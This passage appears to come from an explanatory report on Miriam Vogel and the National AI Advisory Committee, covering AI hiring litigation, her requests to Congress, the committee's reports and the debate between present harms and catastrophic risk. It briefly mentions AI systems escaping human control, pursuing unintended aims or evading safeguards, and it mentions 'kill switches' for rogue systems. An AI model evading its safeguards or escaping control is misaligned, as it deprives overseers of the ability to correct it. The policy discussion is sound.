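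Her 2025 prediction looks right about the direction. Mobley's case has grown, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The Rio Times reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Bot Mutiny lists newer suits against Google, over its Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old, and against xAI, over subscription renewals. These examples show that expensive claims are reaching the courts, though they are not a count of all AI cases.

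These defendants, however, are AI developers and a software vendor, while Vogel mainly warned the companies that use AI. In Axios' *Companies carry more liability for AI than they realize* (September 2024), she said it was "just dangerous" to think only developers were liable. Her argument implies a wave of cases against ordinary employers, but Reuters reported in June 2026 that there had been little litigation over AI tools in hiring, even though more than 80% of American employers use them. Experts told Reuters that many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

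### What she asked Congress for

Vogel made her most specific requests for new rules in her October 2021 testimony, six months before she became chair of the National AI Advisory Committee. She asked Congress to:

- confirm that employment discrimination law applies equally to recommendations that AI makes or supports
- require systems used in "pivotal functions" to be auditable, so that outsiders can put real or invented cases to them
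- specify what sellers of data sets must disclose, on the model of nutrition labels
- collect each company's high-level AI governance plan, and the name of the person responsible, in filings it already makes to regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission

She also wanted money for coding teachers, tax breaks for retraining workers and a study of the jobs AI might create. She said the United States spends about 0.1% of its national income on retraining, a fifth of the average for rich countries.

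A single sentence in a federal statute confirming that existing law already governs AI would stop defendants from arguing the point in every case. It would also survive a change of president, unlike the EEOC's guidance. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a similar measure in Connecticut, which since October 2026 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

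Her audit request would change more. Mobley's lawyers have struggled to show who was scored and how old they were, and a duty to make hiring systems auditable could have produced some of that evidence before anyone sued. Having companies file governance plans is a weaker idea, because a regulator would learn that a company has a plan and whom to call, but not whether the plan works.

### Voluntary commitments, Congress and the states

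In 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems for safety and take other precautions. Vogel told Washington AI Network that this was "just a start". She objected partly because she thought the promises dealt mainly with more powerful future models, while existing systems could already discriminate in hiring, lending and medical diagnosis.

She wanted policymakers to build on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework by making it standard practice within government or in international agreements. She also wanted more public money for AI research, and help for judges without technical training because courts were reaching conflicting results on AI. She was optimistic about Congress, where she saw "deep sophistication" and support from both parties. Two years later, Tech Brew wrote that the chances of major federal AI rules were as slim as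 ever, and Vogel told the publication that she wrote *Governing the Machine* partly because there was so little AI-specific regulation.

Vogel is less clear about the states. In the 2024 article, she and her colleagues describe Colorado's AI law, which sets duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems, as the country's first comprehensive one. They treat the growth of state bills as a reason for companies to prepare. She has been vaguer still about preemption, where a federal law overrides state ones. On Pondering AI, she compared AI rules to speed limits, which vary by place, though every driver knows there is one. That would fit a national minimum with stricter rules in some states, but she didn't say whether Congress should let states go further.

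### Does regulation help innovation?

Vogel calls regulation "a tool" that can build trust and spur innovation. People board planes because they trust the standards that prevent crashes, and they drive because of lane markings, seatbelts and airbags. She reasons that if people trusted AI in the same way, more of them would use it and companies would have a bigger market. She accepts that regulation can be "onerous" and "overbearing", and doesn't want the same rules for every use of AI.

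The strongest objection to new AI rules is that it may be too early to write them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. Regulators know what makes a plane safe, but there is much less agreement on how to test a hiring system or a chatbot, so a law written now could commit companies to the wrong test. Compliance also costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs Google. Vogel herself estimates that a governance system can take two years to build. AI models go out of date faster than that, and foreign competitors may not have to wait.

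Vogel argues by analogy and offers no evidence that regulated AI companies innovate more or win more customers. ChatGPT and its rivals attracted huge numbers of users without the kind of rules she has in mind, so trust in regulation can't be essential to adoption, though it may matter more in medicine or lending.

Her better argument, which she made in 2023, is that companies can't tell what the right steps are when judges reach conflicting results. A clear rule may cost a company less than years of litigation under an old law not written with AI in mind. Workday has been in court since February 2023, and neither it nor the more than 11,500 organisations that use its software can yet be sure who is responsible if its tools discriminate.

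## What did the National AI Advisory Committee recommend under Vogel, and what came of it?

As chair of the National AI Advisory Committee, Vogel could advise the President directly, but she had to agree on the advice with 25 other members, many of them from technology companies. The committee's recommendations were more modest than what she had asked of Congress in 2021. Most of them concern how the federal government should organise its own work on AI.

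### The Year 1 report

The committee published its first report, the *Year 1 Report*, in May 2023, a year after its first meeting. The members agreed on 14 objectives and 24 actions under four themes: trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation. Vogel and her vice chair, James Manyika, warned in an opening letter that biased systems could produce "scaled discrimination". Vogel had made the same point that April at a panel on the draft, where she said code "can undo decades of progress and the perpetrator may not know it", according to the transcript, Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023).

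The committee's first recommendation was to spread the use of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. It wanted the President to order at least three agencies to try the framework and report what they learned within a year. To reach companies, it suggested training, purchasing rules and conditions on federal funding. For example, a software firm bidding for a government contract might have to show that it used the framework or something similar.

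Several of the committee's recommended actions were meant to fill gaps in staffing and leadership. The National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates AI policy from the White House, had lacked a director since August 2022 and had mostly relied on borrowed staff equivalent to three full-time employees. The committee asked for a director and at least six permanent employees. It also proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer, who would push every agency to follow the government's principles for trustworthy AI, and an Emerging Technology Council, which the Vice President could lead.

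No law or executive order required agencies to put a senior official in charge of AI, and some could leave the job to junior staff. The committee wanted each agency to have someone senior enough to decide whether an AI tool was appropriate. An existing technology chief could take on the role, or the agency could appoint a Chief AI Officer.

Another recommended action was to "ensure sufficient resources for AI-related civil rights enforcement". Vogel told Washington AI Network that the Justice Department needed money and expertise for such cases, and that government struggles to match industry salaries. Her argument that existing law governs AI depends on this enforcement.

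### Members and outsiders who wanted more

Four members added a separate statement, which is reprinted in Data & Society's *Member Perspective*. They supported many of the recommendations but thought the committee focused too much on immediate tactics. They wanted it to start from people's rights, as the White House had done in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and called it "insufficient" merely to cite that document. They also wanted Congress to pass a privacy law, followed by rules for public-interest audits, and asked for new protections for workers whose employers use algorithms to hire, monitor and fire them.

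That March, before the report appeared, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2023), a Washington nonprofit, sent Vogel a letter of complaint. It accused the committee of breaking the law on federal advisory committees, hiring a private contractor to write its recommendations, and failing to appoint the law enforcement subcommittee that Congress required. It urged the committee to call for AI legislation and to let the public comment on its draft.

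The committee met some of these demands. It discussed the draft at a public meeting in April, the month the government settled the subcommittee's membership. In the final report, it credits its working groups with the content, which doesn't resolve the complaint about a contractor. But it didn't call for a privacy law or new rules on how companies use AI in any of its 24 recommended actions. At Brookings, Vogel said the committee had read its mandate strictly, as advising the President and the White House. That doesn't quite explain the omission, because a president can ask Congress for a law, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy had pointed out that Biden was already doing so.

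### Why the committee turned to short papers

An annual report was too slow for the year after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, the committee planned to look for ways to work on shorter time frames because generative AI was developing so fast, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. It began holding public sessions nearly every month and publishing papers a few pages long. By its own count in 2024, NAIAC had heard from more than 70 experts and issued 18 sets of recommendations.

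One of these papers, NAIAC's *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023), took up Vogel's complaint that the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies dealt mainly with future models. It argued that older and smaller models also needed testing, because people could use them to learn how to make a weapon, uncover private information or produce falsehoods in bulk. Nobody outside a few companies knew how serious these risks were.

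The committee wanted companies to extend their commitments to any generative AI system they still controlled. Open-source models are harder to test because anyone can modify them and remove their safeguards, so testers learn little about the modified copies by testing the original. Most testing expertise was also inside companies, which can face legal and technical obstacles to working with open-source models. The committee asked NIST to bring companies, universities and civil society together to build shared tests that would work on many variants of a model.

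In October 2023, NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* suggested a rapid response team drawn from several agencies, on the model of cybersecurity. The next month, the committee proposed a pilot system for reporting "adverse events", meaning harm that an AI system causes once it is in use. Developers, companies using AI and ordinary users could all file reports. No central reporting system has followed. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* argues that the government still has to build one, and a campaigner quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* said that no centralised database of incidents exists.

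The literacy paper, also from November 2023, called for a national campaign to help Americans understand AI, through schools, public sessions and social media. The proposal overlaps heavily with Vogel's own message and EqualAI's later work.

In December the committee recommended setting up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to develop ways of measuring and testing AI systems. NIST had already launched the institute in November, as the committee recorded in a later paper. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) nevertheless says of the recommendation that the White House "has now" implemented it. The recommendation may have helped shape the institute, but it can't have been the reason for creating it.

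### Police use of AI

Vogel formally created the law enforcement subcommittee in May 2022, but its members didn't join a public meeting until October 2023. The ten members included an assistant police chief from Miami, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, several academics, and employees of Palantir and Rank One Computing. Vogel isn't on the membership list, which doesn't name a chair. Her role was to chair the full committee, which received and adopted the subcommittee's proposals.

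NIST's *Archived Information* (2025) lists five of the resulting papers, all from 2024. The committee recommended that the government:

- require public policies on how agencies use high-risk AI (February)
- require public summary reports on that use (May)
- narrow the "sensitive law enforcement" exception to the federal inventory of AI uses (February)
- narrow the inventory's exception for "common commercial products" (February)
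- address the field testing of police AI tools (September)

Most of these proposals are about disclosure. If an agency can leave a system out of the inventory, the public may never learn about it. An off-the-shelf product can affect a suspect as much as a custom-built one. Field testing matters because a tool that works well in a vendor's demonstration may do worse with poor footage or a hurried officer. The proposals fit Vogel's earlier argument that outsiders should be able to check AI systems, but that doesn't mean she wrote them.

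### Present harms or catastrophe?

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that they wanted governments to treat the risk as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

That October, the committee responded to the wider debate with a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). The committee said that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" or crowd out AI's benefits. It took no position on whether those arguments were right, and it didn't warn against letting work on existing risks crowd out preparation for a catastrophe. The statement therefore leans towards present harms without giving a reason.

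NAIAC's longer paper from the same month, *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), is more balanced. It draws on a hearing with Bengio, Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The committee listed dangers ranging from job losses to bioweapons and passed on experts' suggestions, including licences for some AI systems, "kill switches" for rogue ones and classified research into losing control of AI. It noted that discrimination and invasions of privacy had already happened, while long-term risks were by definition more uncertain. That is true, but it doesn't settle which risks should come first, because a government also has to consider how bad an uncertain event would be, as it does when it prepares for a pandemic.

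By May 2024 the committee was taking a broader view. In NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) it defined safety as covering everything from biased software to chemical and nuclear catastrophe, and warned against giving any one risk too much weight. It also called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative", citing two computer scientists who had spoken at its hearings. It reported that 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked at what a system could do, not at how people used it or how it affected society. The committee asked for extra money to test use and social effects, so in practice it again leaned towards harms that researchers can already observe. Vogel was chair when the committee approved the paper, but she was not among the six members who contributed to it.

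Her own remarks are consistent with this. Besides her complaint about the voluntary commitments, she gave Washington AI Network the example of a cancer-screening tool tested mainly on white men, which might miss cancer in other patients. Vogel also discussed larger dangers, including military AI and faked videos in elections, but she neither endorsed nor dismissed the idea that AI could escape human control.

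Thomas Larsen, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, made the opposite case to the committee the day before its October 2023 meeting. Larsen (2023) noted that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. He argued that AI was already doing parts of AI research, and that better models would speed up that research and attract more investment, so capabilities might leap within months. He saw a significant chance of serious threats to national security within three to ten years, either from people using AI to build weapons or from systems pursuing aims their designers never intended.

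Larsen didn't trust companies to hold back voluntarily, because competition rewards them for pressing on. He wanted a register of advanced AI chips, a licence requirement for developing or deploying the most powerful models, and a regulator that could pause dangerous projects. He also wanted countries to agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until they know how to make it safe. The Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) points out that the subject fell within the committee's legal remit, which covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks.

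Much of this disagreement is about timing. If dangerous systems are decades away, it makes sense to spend first on harms that already have victims. If they may arrive within ten years and nobody can control them, a government that waits for firm evidence could get it too late. Larsen predicted that AI would soon pass human level on tests of mathematics and programming, and it has. This supports his view of how fast AI is advancing, but it doesn't directly support his fear that people will lose control of it.

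Some of the committee's proposals would help in either case. An incident reporting system could pick up a biased hiring tool as well as a model that evades its safeguards. But other measures, such as a chip register to guard against rogue systems or a bias audit to protect job applicants, address only one of the two problems. The government has limited money and staff, so it has to choose between them, and the committee's broad definition of safety is little help in doing so.

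### Did the committee influence Biden's executive order?

President Biden signed the AI Executive Order on 30 October 2023, five months after the Year 1 report. The committee later wrote that the order "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations", and its year-two report sets its advice beside matching passages, though some match better than others. The committee was crediting itself, including for agency AI officers, while Vogel was its chair.

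| Committee's advice, May 2023 | Biden's order, October 2023 | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| A senior AI official in each agency, possibly a Chief AI Officer | A Chief AI Officer in each agency | Close |
| At least three agencies to pilot the NIST framework | A range of agencies to adopt it | Close, and the order goes further |
| A national resource giving researchers computing power and data | A pilot of that resource | Close, but the order cites a different task force |
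| A council on all emerging technology | A White House council on AI | Partial |
| An international coalition on AI for the climate | Partnerships on AI for science, energy and national security | Loose |

The committee's list has no match for the government-wide Chief Responsible AI Officer or the money for civil rights enforcement. The committee did count the order's language on equity and workers' rights as a success, matching it to the separate statement that four members had published because they thought the main report neglected their position.

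The committee's best claim to have influenced the order is its advice on agency AI officers, which was specific and came first. But the idea could have reached the White House by another route. The committee drew on Stanford research that one of its members, Daniel Ho, had co-written and that officials could read directly. White House staff had also briefed the committee while it was preparing its report, so ideas may have travelled in both directions. None of the passages the committee quotes from the order mentions its work. There is better evidence of influence in the Senate. According to the committee, the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill that did not become law, cited its work as a foundation.

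### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found that the council of agency AI officers still existed in June 2026. Officials under Biden used the council to set common safeguards as agencies adopted AI, but its main job under Trump is to speed up adoption, with managing risk as a supporting task.

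Denford and colleagues identified 17 members of Biden's council and nine of Trump's. They report that 89% of Trump's members came from government jobs, compared with 19% of Biden's. This contrast is less reliable than it looks because they classified Biden's members by the job they held before joining and Trump's by their current one. The change in written policy is better evidence. It gives AI officers more reason to focus on how soon their agency can start using a tool, and may make them less likely to ask whether the agency should use it.

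The committee also adjusted how it presented its recommendations. On 28 January 2025, it voted to approve ten priorities for Trump's administration. At the meeting, Vogel commended him for addressing AI so early and called the list "the start of a dialog", according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025).

The ten areas were the workforce, AI literacy, education, science, health, government, small business, governance, law enforcement and "AI for the American people". The committee again asked for a national literacy campaign, on the same day that EqualAI announced its own literacy initiative. It also wanted Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law and give it more money. It wanted NIST and the Education Department to write a version of the risk framework for schools.

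Akin Gump's item-by-item summary includes no request for civil rights enforcement money. The law enforcement priority had also changed, from disclosing which AI tools agencies use to a White House task force on threats to people's digital safety. Competitiveness now came first among the aims. The committee was still asking the White House to fully staff the National AI Initiative Office, a request that had barely changed since 2023.
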